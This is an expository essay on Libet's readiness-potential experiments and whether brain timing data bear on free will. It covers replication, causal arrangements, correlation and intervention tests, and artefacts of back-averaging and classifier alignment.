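# Can the timing of readiness signals in the brain tell us anything about free will?

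## Libet's experiment and the argument from timing

When people make a small movement at a moment of their choosing, the brain's electrical activity starts to change before any muscle becomes active. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke described this change in 1965. It is a slow negative drift in the voltage at the scalp that can begin a second or more before the movement, and neuroscientists call it the readiness potential (RP) or, in German, the Bereitschaftspotential.

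In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist in San Francisco, compared the start of this drift with the moment at which people said they had become aware of wanting to move. The drift came first, by about a third of a second. This conflicts with a common assumption about free will, that brain signals reflecting a decision should appear only after the person has made it (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025, *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*). Scientists and philosophers have since used Libet's result to argue that conscious intentions do not cause actions, and some go on to deny free will altogether. By June 2021 Libet's two main articles on the subject had more than 6,800 citations (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021, *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*).

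Libet's earlier work gave him reason to expect awareness to come late. As *Decoding time from space* (2026) recounts, he had stimulated the brain's touch area directly and found that the stimulation had to last about half a second before the person felt anything. He proposed that every conscious experience requires a substantial period of brain activity. If this is true of the experience of wanting to move, the brain activity that leads to a movement should begin before the person is aware of wanting to move.

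### The 1983 experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) studied six right-handed college students in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*. One student's brain recordings were too weak for much use, so the results come from the other five. Each student had at least one training session and then six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart.

The participant sat in a reclining chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away. A spot of light began to circle near the rim, clockwise from 12 o'clock, like a fast second hand, completing each revolution in 2.56 seconds. The scale around the screen was marked with the sixty "seconds" of an ordinary clock face, each lasting about 43 milliseconds (ms). The participant let the spot go round once and then, whenever they felt like it, bent the fingers or wrist of the right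 hand in one quick movement. In most sessions the experimenters also told participants not to plan the moment, and "to let the urge to act appear on its own at any time". After the movement the spot kept moving for another 500 to 800 ms. The computer varied this interval at random so that participants could not infer when they had moved from where the spot stopped.

Meanwhile, electrodes on the forearm recorded the electromyogram (EMG), the electrical activity of the muscle. Its first burst marks movement onset, which is time zero, so −200 ms means 200 ms before movement onset. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG). The RP is too small to distinguish from other brain activity in a single trial, so the experimenters aligned the EEG from 40 movements at movement onset and averaged it, a procedure known as back-averaging. Activity unrelated to the movement tends to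 cancel out, leaving what the 40 trials have in common. As a result, Libet's team had one RP for each series of 40 movements and no RP onset for any individual movement.

Within a few seconds of each trial the participant recalled where the spot had been at a particular moment. Three kinds of series asked about three different moments:

- W: when the participant first became aware of wanting to move.
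- M: when the participant became aware of actually having moved.
- S: when the participant felt a weak pulse on the back of the hand. In these series there was no movement, and the experimenter delivered the pulse at irregular times.

M and S served as checks. In an S series, the experimenters knew when the pulse had come, so they could measure the error in a participant's clock reading. The M series tested whether participants could distinguish wanting to move from moving. Neither checks W directly, because only the participant has access to the awareness that W is meant to date. Researchers therefore have to estimate the moment of awareness from the participant's report.

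As a further safeguard, the team had participants report in two ways. In some sessions they read the position off the dial, and in others they only judged whether the spot's final position came before or after the remembered one. The two methods gave similar values. The experimenters also asked whether any movements had come as a surprise, with no urge beforehand, and three of the five participants said that a few had.

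### What Libet found and what he concluded

In 20 of the 37 series that measured W, participants reported no planning and the averaged EEG showed a fairly abrupt negative shift, which began on average at −535 ms. Most writers quote −550 ms. In another 12 series, participants had planned some of the movements a little ahead, and the RP began at about −1,025 ms. W averaged −204 ms, M −86 ms and S −47 ms. The RP began about 340 ms before W in the 20 unplanned series, and it preceded W in all 37.

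The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. In five further unplanned series, all from two participants, the RP began at only −270 ms when the experimenters judged its onset by eye, which gave a lead of 87 ms. When they instead placed the onset at the point where 90 per cent of the area under the curve still lay ahead, the lead in the same series was 334 ms. M is also odd, because participants on average dated their awareness of moving to a time before their muscles became active. Libet and colleagues suggested that M tracks the brain's outgoing command rather than the feeling of the moving hand.

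Libet and his colleagues concluded that "cerebral initiation of a spontaneous, freely voluntary act can begin unconsciously". Libet did not think this ruled out free will. He thought a person could still consciously veto the act between W and the movement, and he located free will in that veto. He estimated that this window lasts about 100 ms, from awareness at −150 ms (W, after a 50 ms correction for clock-reading error) to −50 ms, after which the rest of the cortex can no longer stop the movement.

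There is little evidence for the veto. Participants mentioned urges that they had let pass, but no EEG of those occasions exists because the computer stored a recording only when a muscle burst triggered it, as the philosopher Alfred Mele points out in *Free Will and Science* (2011). Libet also ran a separate test in which participants prepared to move at a prearranged clock time and then held back in the last 100 to 200 ms. An RP appeared, which shows that an RP-like drift can occur without a movement after it. But these participants knew in advance that they were not going to move, so it is doubtful that they ever had an intention to move that they could veto.

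### Urges, intentions and decisions

The experimenters asked participants to report the time of "wanting" to move, but also described the experience to them as an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", although these words differ in meaning. Most participants settled on "wanting" or "urge".

An urge is a felt pull towards doing something, which a person may follow or ignore. An intention settles what the person will do. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, illustrate the difference with a man who wants to go to two parties on the same evening, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. Wanting to go to both leaves the matter open, but once he intends to go to San Diego, it is settled and he starts making travel plans. A decision, on Mele's account, is the momentary act of forming an intention. Many intentions arise without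 a decision. For example, someone who unlocks the same office door every morning intends to unlock it today without having to decide to. A proximal intention is an intention to do something now, and a distal intention is one to do something later, such as phoning a friend tomorrow. The argument about timing concerns proximal intentions.

Mele took part in a Libet-style experiment and waited for urges to flex his wrist, but none came. Instead, he silently said "now!" to himself, flexed at once, and reported where the spot had been when he said it. The event he reported looks much more like a decision than an urge, but its time would have been recorded as W like anyone else's report. If most of Libet's participants were reporting the time of an urge, however, they may have decided to act on it after W, and the RP may reflect whatever produced the urge.

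The wording of the instructions may affect the results. When Braun and colleagues pooled the experiments, W was −160 ms when the instructions used the word "urge" and −98 ms when they used "intention". That difference could be due to chance, but the interval between W and M was reliably longer with "urge" (153 ms against 124 ms).

Even with the word fixed, there are several events to date. Triggiani and colleagues separate eight, four for the intention and four for the movement:

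| Event | Libet's average | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Onset of the brain state that is the intention (or wanting) | −550 ms | Start of the RP, on Libet's interpretation |
| 1a. The person becomes conscious of it | −150 ms | W, with Libet's correction |
| 1b. The time the person reports for it | −200 ms | W |
| 1c. The person makes the report | A few seconds after the movement | Procedure |
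| 2. Movement onset | 0 | EMG |
| 2a. The person becomes conscious of moving | Unknown | M is meant to estimate it |
| 2b. The time the person reports for that | −86 ms | M |
| 2c. The person makes the report | A few seconds after the movement | Procedure |

The instruments and procedure establish when people move, what times they report and when they report them, but nobody observes 1a or 2a. Researchers can measure the start of the RP, but the claim that an intention starts then is an interpretation. Triggiani and colleagues add that when people report can affect what they report, and that brain processes and thoughts last tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so "the time" of an intention could be its beginning, its end or some point between.

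Some researchers would treat event 1 and event 1a as the same event. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, for example, held that intentions are conscious by definition. On that definition, the RP cannot be an unconscious intention. The worry is then that the intention, which arises when awareness does, may come too late to help cause the movement.

### How well the order replicates

Braun and colleagues pooled 43 studies with 804 participants. Many of these studies measured times from a button press, which comes about 60 ms after the muscle becomes active, so the team shifted those times to make them comparable with Libet's. On average, the readiness potential (RP) began 698 ms before movement onset, and participants reported the urge to move (W) at 122 ms before it. They reported the movement itself (M) at 13 ms after onset, which is easier to believe than Libet's figure of 86 ms before.

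The pooled estimate of the gap between RP onset and W is −479 ms, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −614 to −344 ms. This is smaller than the difference between the pooled figures for RP onset (−698 ms) and W (−122 ms) because each figure comes from a different set of studies. The W figure is based on 33 studies, but the gap figure is based on only six, with 53 participants in total. Another six studies had recorded brain activity without publishing its onset, and Braun and colleagues asked for the onset times or raw data but received neither.

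Although there are few studies, the order looks sound. The team estimated that 95 per cent of comparable studies would have a true gap between −842 and −116 ms, a range that is very wide but entirely below zero. The corresponding range for RP onset relative to the movement is −1,474 to +79 ms, so the timing of the onset is much less certain. This is partly because the studies determined the onset in different ways, and some used the lateralized readiness potential (LRP), the later part of the signal, which is stronger over the side of the brain that controls the moving hand.

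W also varies, with averages from −74 to about −355 ms in the studies that Triggiani and colleagues review. Braun and colleagues found only one full replication of the 1983 experiment, by Tomáš Dominik and colleagues in 2018, and its W was about 100 ms later than Libet's. Dominik's team suspected that training explained the difference, because only Libet's participants had practised on the skin pulses with feedback. Laboratories still use the clock, and *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) treats W as an estimate of when a conscious intention occurs.

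### The argument in four premises

Getting from these times to a conclusion about free will takes several assumptions, which writers on the subject often leave unstated:

1. The start of the RP dates the decision to move.
2. W dates the moment at which the person becomes aware of that decision.
3. Whatever comes after the decision can be neither its cause nor the cause of the movement.
4. An action is free only if a conscious decision or intention is among its causes.

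The RP starts before W, so premises 1 and 2 imply that the decision comes before the awareness of it. Premise 3 then implies that the awareness plays no part in causing the movement, and premise 4 implies that the movement is not free.

Premise 1 comes from Libet, and Mele (2013) has disputed it in *Free Will and Neuroscience*. The 1983 paper makes a more cautious claim, that the brain "decides" to initiate the act or, "at the least", to "prepare to initiate" it. The argument requires the stronger reading, that the brain has decided to act, because a brain preparing a movement may not yet have settled on making it.

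Premise 2 relies on participants' memory, reported seconds later, of where a moving spot was. The order would be wrong only if they dated their awareness too late by more than the whole gap between the readiness signal and reported awareness, which was about 340 ms in Libet's unplanned series and nearly 480 ms in the pooled data. A smaller error would not change the order, but it could still eliminate or double the time available for a veto.

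Timing data cannot test premise 4, which concerns what free action is. Mele calls the equivalent step in his own version of the argument a theoretical premise. He also states a further inference that the four premises leave out, from the movements in the laboratory to human actions in general. Libet and colleagues made only part of this inference. They regarded a wrist movement with nothing at stake as an ideal case of a freely voluntary act, and they extended their result to other spontaneous acts. They wrote that their evidence did not exclude conscious initiation and control of actions that follow conscious deliberation.

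Premise 3 makes two claims. The first is that if the decision really falls at −550 ms, awareness at −200 ms did not produce it. Nobody disputes this, because an effect cannot come before its cause. The second, much bolder claim is that awareness did not cause the movement either. Henry Roediger and two co-authors made this claim in 2008, when they wrote that "clearly" a conscious intention cannot cause an action if a neural event correlated with the action comes before the intention. But awareness at −200 ms comes after the decision and before the movement, and that order leaves open whether awareness helps cause the movement.

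## Causal arrangements that produce the same order of events

One event can regularly precede another without causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), a barometer falls shortly before a storm, reliably enough that people use barometers to forecast storms. A drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm, and the falling mercury has no effect on the weather.

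The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard made the same point about Libet's result in a published exchange with Libet, Haggard and Libet's *Conscious Intention and Brain Activity* (2001). A cause has to come before its effect, but coming before is not enough to make something a cause. Libet's order, with the RP first, then the reported time of awareness (W) and then the movement, could arise under at least four causal arrangements:

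- **Causal chain.** The decision produces awareness, and awareness produces the movement.
- **Common cause.** The decision produces awareness and, by a separate route, the movement. Awareness happens to come earlier because its route is shorter.
- **Reconstruction.** The decision produces the movement, and the person works out afterwards, from the movement and its effects, when the intention must have occurred. W is an early time, but the movement helps to produce it.
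- **Identity.** Awareness is part of the decision process and not a separate event that the decision produces later.

### An early cause can act through a later one

Roediger and his co-authors thought that if an earlier neural event correlates with an action, the conscious intention plays no part in causing it. Mele replies with the example of a firecracker. Someone lights the fuse, the fuse burns, and the firecracker explodes. The lighting comes before the burning and correlates with the explosion, but it would be absurd to conclude that the burning did not cause the explosion. The lighting causes the explosion by making the fuse burn, and if the fuse had gone out halfway, there would have been no explosion.

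Mele uses the firecracker to defend the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's hypothesis that conscious proximal intentions are part of the causal chain leading to the wrist movements in Libet's experiment. He describes two ways this could work. Participants may wait for a conscious urge and treat it as a "go" signal, as runners treat a starting pistol. Or they may treat it as a signal to decide immediately whether to move or wait a little longer. In both cases, the brain activity at the start of the RP could generate the urge, but it would lead to a movement only because the participant noticed the urge and responded to it.

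Libet's instructions make this plausible, since he asked participants to let the urge appear on its own. Starting from that instruction, Batthyany argues in *Mental Causation after Libet and Soon* that people do not choose their urges, any more than they choose to be hungry, and that even firm believers in conscious control accept this. Both they and those who deny conscious control should therefore expect unconscious brain activity to come before an urge. If W dates an urge, both sides predict the order that Libet found.

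Gilberto Gomes (1999), in *Volition and the readiness potential*, gives a more detailed version of the chain, in which the early part of the RP is an indirect cause of the movement. He distinguishes an intention to act now, which a person can still abandon, from the final decision, which triggers the movement. The brain activity behind the early RP prepares the intention, and the intention contributes to the final decision. Gomes infers from the urges that participants let pass, and from Libet's veto test, that neither the early RP nor the intention is enough to produce a movement.

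In this sequence, someone who acts deliberately becomes aware of the intention before the final decision, and this awareness can influence the decision. When someone acts on impulse, the intention leads straight to the decision, and they become aware of having decided only once the movement is under way. Gomes still counts impulsive acts as voluntary. He compares a person's tic with their deliberate imitation of it. The two movements may feel alike, but only the imitation feels like something the person did.

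Gomes's account predicts a longer RP before deliberate acts than before impulsive ones. Libet's RPs did start earlier in the series where participants reported some planning. This is weak support because planning a movement a second or more ahead is different from noticing an intention just before acting.

A review of Mele's book *Effective Intentions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants that a process can have early and late initiators and that a conscious decision may be one of the late ones. But the reviewer suspects that sceptics are really worried that the process began before the agent had any conscious part in it. If so, pointing to earlier links in the causal chain confirms their fear. This worry is about what a free action requires (premise 4), so someone who shares it can still accept that awareness helps to cause the movement.

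### Wegner's theory of conscious will

The best-known common-cause account comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner. In *The mind's best trick* (2003), he starts from the everyday experience of thinking about doing something and then doing it, which makes it seem obvious that the thought caused the action. The person would have the same experience if unconscious processes had produced both, because they observe the thought and the action but not what caused either.

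Wegner concludes that the feeling of having willed an action is an inference. He and Thalia Wheatley set out three conditions for it in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999). The thought must come shortly before the action (priority) and match it (consistency), and there must be no other obvious cause (exclusivity). Someone who thinks of turning on a light, flips the switch and sees the light come on feels that they did it. The feeling is weaker if they notice another person's hand on a second switch across the room.

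Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with a computer mouse that a participant moved together with a confederate, who secretly worked for the experimenters. The mouse moved a cursor over a screen showing about fifty small objects, and both people wore headphones. On some trials the confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan, without the participant noticing. Participants gave higher ratings of how far they had intended the stop when they heard the word "swan" one or five seconds before it, but not when they heard the word 30 seconds before or one second after. The word also had no effect on where participants stopped when nobody forced them, so it changed their feeling of having acted without guiding the action.

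A person can also cause an action without feeling that they did. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of someone who cannot speak while that person types. Many helpers sincerely believed they were not influencing the typing, but controlled tests showed that the words came from the helpers.

These cases show that people can be wrong about whether they caused something. The claim that conscious thoughts never cause actions is much stronger, and Wegner's statements about it differ. In his 2003 article, he asks whether his evidence means that conscious thought does not cause action and answers, "It does not mean this at all." In his 2002 book, as Mele quotes it, he writes that "the real causal mechanisms underlying behavior are never present in consciousness". Pacherie objects that evidence that the experience of willing is sometimes mistaken does not show that it always is.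 In the swan experiment, another person moved the mouse, so the result reveals little about what happens when people move it themselves.

Mele identifies an assumption that would complete Wegner's argument, that all actions come about in basically the same way. If some actions happen without a conscious intention, and all actions have the same kind of cause, then conscious intentions are never among the causes. But the assumption is ambiguous. If it means only that every action has brain events among its causes, it is true, and some of those events could be the physical side of conscious intentions. If it means that every action comes only from the processes behind a helper's unwitting typing, it assumes what Wegner needs to prove.

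On the common-cause account of Libet's experiment, some brain activity before −550 ms both starts the movement and produces the experience of wanting to move. Wegner's own diagram shows one unconscious cause for the thought and another for the action, which may or may not be connected. But his account needs them to be connected, because otherwise it would be a coincidence that people who feel they are about to move then do so. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the general principle that if two kinds of event are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause.

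A common cause would also rule out less than the slogan "conscious intentions do not cause actions" suggests. The decision would still cause the movement, and only the awareness of the decision would play no part in causing it. The philosopher Richard Holton made a similar point about Wegner's theory, arguing that whatever makes a willing conscious may lie outside the causal process, and not the willing itself. Gomes's impulsive acts have roughly this structure. The person decides, the decision moves the hand, and awareness of the decision comes later.

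Awareness that plays no part in causing one movement may still affect what happens next. Wegner compares the feeling of will to a compass, which shows the ship's heading but does not steer. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018), Mele points out that Wegner also describes this feeling as alerting people to their own actions, and alerting someone affects them. If a person then reports what they were about to do, awareness has helped cause the movements of speech. Gomes adds that awareness of a decision can help people correct an action or avoid repeating it, and that it makes guilt possible.

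### Reports that follow the movement, and awareness that is part of the decision

In the chain and common-cause arrangements, W estimates the time of an event that happened before the movement. If W is a reconstruction, it does so only in part or not at all. The participant moves and, a few seconds later, has to name a time for the intention. They may not have registered a time, or may remember it only vaguely, so they place the intention a little before the movement, when intentions usually occur. Haggard holds that awareness of intention depends partly on the movement a person actually makes, and several experiments have changed W by altering what happens after the movement.

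Reconstruction concerns how participants arrive at the time they report, so it leaves open when, or whether, they were aware of an intention before moving. A participant may have been aware of an intention 400 ms before moving, and that awareness may have helped cause the movement, even if the participant later used the movement to infer a time of 200 ms before it. The participant may instead have had no such awareness before moving.

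In the identity arrangement, the brain events measured by the RP are the conscious decision. Gomes attributes this view to the philosopher Thomas Bittner. On Bittner's view, a decision takes time, like any physical process, and the person needs the 350 ms between RP onset and W to become aware of the whole of it. If he is right, there is no earlier unconscious decision that could leave the conscious one without a role. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has raised a related possibility, that participants are already conscious of their decision at −550 ms but misdate it because they have to match it to the position of a moving spot.

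Gomes accepts that it takes time to become aware of a decision, but he thinks Bittner places the start of the decision too early. People who move as soon as they intend to do not experience a half-second gap between intending and moving, although half a second is long enough to see several separate flashes. If awareness of the intention lags behind the intention, awareness of the movement should lag behind the movement by a similar amount. The experienced interval should therefore be close to the actual one, and since the experienced interval is short, the intention must come much less than 550 ms before the movement.

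On average, Libet's participants judged that they wanted to move (W) 118 ms before they moved (M). If both reports lag equally, Gomes's argument places the intention roughly 120 ms before the movement. The argument depends on the lags being equal, which nobody has measured. It also counts only against a decision that is complete when the RP begins. A decision process could begin 550 ms before the movement and finish close to it, with awareness arising as part of the last stage.

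### What correlations could show

Since the order is the same in all four arrangements, researchers have to look for something else that differs. One candidate is the way the times vary from trial to trial. The relevant idea is screening off, a term that Reichenbach introduced. An event C screens off A from E if, once it is known whether C occurred, learning about A does not change the probability of E:

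P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

In two kinds of causal structure, a correlation between A and E disappears once C is taken into account. The first is a chain from A through C to E. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, unprotected sex can lead to AIDS through HIV infection, but among people with HIV, those who got it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who got it another way. The second is a common cause, where C produces both A and E. Air pressure affects both the barometer reading and the weather, so once the pressure is known, the reading adds nothing to the forecast. As David Papineau notes, "controlling for" C in this sense doesn't require an experiment, only looking at the right conditional probabilities.

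In Libet's task, the two arrangements produce different statistical patterns. If the decision causes awareness and awareness causes the movement, then among trials with the same time of awareness, the time of the decision is unrelated to the time of the movement. If the decision causes awareness and the movement separately, then among trials with the same decision time, the time of awareness is unrelated to the time of the movement.

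Suppose that awareness comes on average 300 ms after the decision, with a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance from the average) of 60 ms. The movement comes 500 ms after the decision, with an SD of 80 ms. Two arrangements could produce these numbers:

- In a causal chain, the movement follows awareness by 200 ms, with an SD of 53 ms. The two variations are independent, so their squares add up: 60² + 53² is about 80². If awareness is 60 ms late on some trial, the movement tends to be 60 ms late too. The delay from decision to awareness and the delay from decision to movement correlate at 60/80, or 0.75.
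- Under a common cause, the decision triggers awareness after about 300 ms and, separately, the movement after about 500 ms. A late awareness reveals nothing about the movement, and the correlation is 0.

The averages and the spreads are identical, so a diagram of average times, like the one usually drawn for Libet's experiment, would look the same for both.

In practice the difference is harder to see, because researchers have only the reported time of awareness, W, and reading a clock adds error. If that error has an SD of 100 ms, the correlation in the chain falls from 0.75 to about 0.39. With 40 movements, the number in one of Libet's series, a correlation of that size would reach statistical significance only about 70 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.39 is also ambiguous, because perfectly accurate reports would give nearly the same figure if the decision influenced the movement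 both directly and through awareness, and about half of any delay in awareness carried over to the movement.

A positive correlation does not prove a chain either, because reconstruction produces one as well. Suppose that participants work out W by placing it 200 ms before the movement, with a scatter of 100 ms. The report then correlates with the movement at 0.62, more strongly than in the chain. A second comparison can help here, between the delay from decision to movement and the gap between W and the movement:

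| Arrangement (errors in W of SD 100 ms) | Delay to W against delay to movement | Delay to movement against gap between W and movement |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Common cause | 0 | 0.57 |
| Reconstruction | 0.62 | 0 |

In a reconstruction, the gap between W and the movement does not depend on how long the decision took to produce the movement, because participants place W at the same typical distance before every movement. In the other two arrangements, the gap tends to be longer when the decision takes longer to produce the movement. An identity arrangement would be hard to distinguish from a common cause, because the reported time would differ from the time of the decision only by a constant lag and random error, and the correlation in the first column would again be 0.

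All of these figures depend on timing the decision on every trial, which back-averaging does not allow. Researchers who use it can measure only the gap between W and the movement. In the example, the true gap between awareness and movement averages 200 ms in both arrangements, with an SD of 53 ms in the chain and 100 ms under the common cause. That difference in SD would help tell them apart only if the spread of each step were known in advance, because a chain whose last step had an SD of 100 ms would produce gaps with the same mean and SD as the common cause.

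No distribution of gaps between the reported time of awareness (W) and the movement can distinguish a common cause from a causal chain. With a common cause, awareness should occasionally come after the movement (in about 2 per cent of trials in the example), which is impossible in a chain. But clock-reading errors of 100 ms would put W after the movement in about 4 per cent of trials even in a chain.

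A rough estimate of when each decision happened could be worse than none. Suppose that the decision causes both awareness and the movement, that neither of these affects the other, and that a brain signal dates the decision with an error of SD 100 ms. Whenever the signal puts the decision 100 ms too early, the delays to awareness and to the movement both look 100 ms too long. The two delays would then correlate at 0.67 even if reports of awareness were perfect. Studies that relate W to brain signals have to deal with this problem.

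Even perfect timing of all three events would not show whether awareness causes the movement. Participants might be drowsier on some trials than on others, and drowsiness might delay awareness and the movement by the same amount, with an SD of 60 ms. If the timing of the movement also varied independently with an SD of 53 ms, the averages, the spreads and the correlation of 0.75 would be exactly those of the chain, but awareness would have no effect on the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a general version of this problem, in which two sets of equations fit the same observed correlations but describe different causal structures. Their predictions differ only about what would happen if someone intervened to change one of the variables.

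### Changing awareness to see whether the movement changes

A more direct test is to change one event and see whether the other changes. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have developed an interventionist view of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Pearl writes do(X) for setting X to a value, as opposed to observing that it has that value. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but a needle pushed down by hand is not, because the push breaks the connection between the needle and the air pressure.

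In the worked example, an experimenter would make awareness occur 50 ms earlier without changing the decision process. If awareness were a link in a causal chain from the decision to the movement, the movement would also come 50 ms earlier. If awareness and the movement only shared a common cause, the movement would not shift. It would not shift in the drowsiness case either, which the correlations could not distinguish from a chain. If the decision affected the movement both directly and through awareness, the movement would come between 0 and 50 ms earlier, and the size of the shift would measure how much of the influence passes through awareness.

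The change has to be the right kind of change. Woodward's four conditions, applied to awareness, are:

1. The intervention alone determines whether or when awareness occurs, overriding its usual causes.
2. The intervention does not affect the movement except through awareness.
3. Nothing that influences the movement by another route also brings about the intervention.
4. The other causes of the movement, above all the decision process, stay as they were.

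These rules are easy to break. The encyclopedia entry's example for the second condition is a drug trial in which giving patients the pill leads to recovery through a placebo effect, while the drug itself does nothing. Similarly, an experimenter might ask participants to pay close attention to their intentions so that they notice them earlier. If the movements then changed, the extra attention might have altered how participants prepared to move, without awareness of the intention making any difference. Comparing trials in which people happened to be aware of an intention with trials in which they were not would break the first condition, because the experimenter would not have controlled their awareness. Some experiments come closer to the ideal by stimulating the brain or interfering with the movement.

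A deeper difficulty arises if awareness is nothing over and above brain activity. Many philosophers hold that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. An experimenter could then change awareness only by changing the neural activity that realises it, and this activity might affect the movement directly. If awareness and its neural basis are treated as rival causes, no experiment could meet the second and fourth conditions. Some philosophers conclude that interventionism leaves mental states no causal role. Gebharter (2024) examines this argument's assumption that the mental strictly supervenes on the physical. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments wrongly require a test to change awareness while holding its neural basis fixed, which nobody can do.

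Mele proposes that experimenters take the simpler approach of testing whether the physical correlate of an intention is among the causes of an action. For a physicalist, proof that it is would also prove that the intention is. Someone could accept this evidence and still doubt that the intention itself did anything, but no experiment could settle that doubt, because experimenters can't separate conscious intentions from their physical correlates to see what each does alone. Mele therefore distinguishes two claims called epiphenomenalism. Philosophers use the word for the view that mental events have no physical effects, which is compatible with their physical correlates having many. The view he attributes to Wegner is that not even the physical correlates of conscious intentions help to cause the corresponding actions. This second view can be tested scientifically.

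Mele's point that an intention causes a movement if its neural basis does leaves open whether awareness of the intention contributes. Under a common cause, the intention would cause the movement even though awareness did nothing. To support a causal chain, an experiment has to show that the neural activity underlying awareness of the intention makes a difference to the movement. In principle, an experimenter could change that activity and leave the activity underlying the decision alone, provided that the two are distinct. If awareness is part of the decision process, as in the identity arrangement, they may not be distinct enough to separate, and there would no longer be two candidate causes of the movement.

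## What the start of the readiness potential marks

The first premise of the argument from timing is that the start of the RP marks the time of the decision to move. Researchers find that start on a curve averaged over many movements, because they cannot see it in the recording of a single one. How they compute the average limits what they can conclude from the curve's start.

### How researchers obtain the curve

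Back-averaging lines up stretches of EEG at movement onset and averages them. To date the start of the readiness potential in the resulting curve, the experimenter has to choose a baseline and a rule for deciding when the curve has left it. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012), for example, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene took the EEG from 3.5 seconds before each button press to 1 second after it, and used the average voltage between 3 and 2.5 seconds before the press as the baseline.

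This procedure keeps only stretches of EEG that end in a movement, so the average would not show whether the same drift also happens when no movement follows.

The onset of the average also depends on the trials in which the voltage changes earliest. Suppose that the voltage drops abruptly in each of 40 trials, at times spread evenly between −500 and −100 ms. The average falls steadily from −500 to −100 ms, so it looks like a ramp although no trial contains one. It also starts about 200 ms before the drop in a typical trial. If participants became aware of an intention 100 ms after each drop, the average time of awareness would be −200 ms, and the experimenter would find a gap of 300 ms, three times the real one. If participants instead became aware at exactly −200 ms in every trial, the averages would be the same, but awareness would come before the drop in a quarter of the trials. Libet's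 comparison has this weakness because W is an average over all trials, while the RP onset depends on the earliest ones.

It is also unclear where an RP starts. If an RP is a straight ramp, a researcher can date the corner where it leaves the baseline. But many RPs look more like an exponential curve, which rises gradually and has no corner. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *What Is the Readiness Potential?* that there is no principled reason to choose one time over another as the start of such a curve. This may be why two ways of finding the onset gave such different leads in five of Libet's series. Even his finding that RPs begin earlier when participants have planned ahead is uncertain, because a later study with more participants found the opposite.

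Studying single movements would avoid these problems, but the RP is not visible in a single trial because it is about ten times weaker than the other activity in the EEG. Researchers have needed more than 30 trials to bring it out. A filter could extract it from one trial only if they already knew what a single RP looks like. False positives would also be a problem, because when an RP-like drift occurs and no movement follows, researchers cannot tell whether it was a random fluctuation or a genuine RP that failed to produce a movement.

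Schurger and colleagues' 2021 review describes the few attempts to detect the readiness potential (RP) in individual trials. In one, the signals came at varying times before the movement and were statistically indistinguishable from the fluctuations of a resting brain. Attempts to predict movements in real time from single RPs did only modestly better than chance. It is therefore unclear whether every movement has its own small RP or whether the RP appears only when trials are averaged.

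The average also retains anything else that regularly happens before the movement, whether or not it helps to produce the movement. Watching a clock is one example. Jeff Miller and two co-authors found in *Effects of Clock Monitoring on Electroencephalographic Activity* (2011) that the signal before key presses was larger when participants were also monitoring a clock, as Libet's participants had to do. The clock cannot explain the whole RP, since Kornhuber and Deecke found an RP without using one. But they had asked their participants to leave at least 15 and no more than about 25 seconds between movements, so those participants still had to keep track of time.

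Similar slow drifts appear when people are only waiting for something. One of them, the stimulus-preceding negativity, builds up before people receive important information, such as feedback on their performance, even when they have no movement to prepare. Part of the RP may therefore reflect waiting or attention to time.

### What aligning data to an event can create

Suppose a hydrologist takes years of records of a river's level, lines them up at each moment the river overflowed and averages them. The average level rises for days before the flood. The rise is real, since a river does not jump to the top of its bank, but she has left out the many times the river rose nearly as far and fell again. If she said that the typical flood began when the average started to climb, she would be dating an event that may never have happened.

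Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, show how the same selection can mislead researchers who use classifiers, computer programs trained on labelled examples. Several teams have trained classifiers on brain scans taken seconds before a participant pressed a left or right button. The classifiers identified the side better than chance, and the teams took this as evidence that the brain activity contained information about the coming choice.

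Rusconi and Valleriani distinguish classifying from predicting. An analyst who classifies already knows that a press came at time zero and uses the earlier activity to work out whether it was left or right. Predicting means saying what will happen from the activity so far, without knowing that a press is about to come.

They illustrate the difference with a random walk. A walker in a narrow room steps left or right with equal probability. Each end wall has a button for a lamp, and the walker presses it on every arrival. The lamp lights up only if the power is on, which happens at rare, random moments. The power is off for so long in between that the walker's current position doesn't help predict which lamp will light up next. Rusconi and Valleriani simulated many such walks, aligned them at the moment a lamp lit up and trained a standard classifier to tell left from right. Its accuracy rose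 above 50 per cent several steps before the lamp lit up and reached 100 per cent when it did.

The information comes from aligning the record to the flash. Suppose the power is always on and the walker is one step from the left wall. The chance that the left lamp will light at the next step is one half. But if we know that some lamp lights then, the chance is 1, because the walker cannot reach the other wall in one step. An analyst working backwards from the flash knows that a lamp lit at that step, but someone watching the walker beforehand does not.

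How early accuracy starts to rise depends on how slowly the walker crosses the room. When Rusconi and Valleriani let the walker jump to any position in a single step, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent. Brain activity also changes slowly, so its value at one moment resembles its value shortly before, a property called autocorrelation. The simulation shows that a classifier can succeed on data that contain no predictive information, but it doesn't show whether real brain signals contain any.

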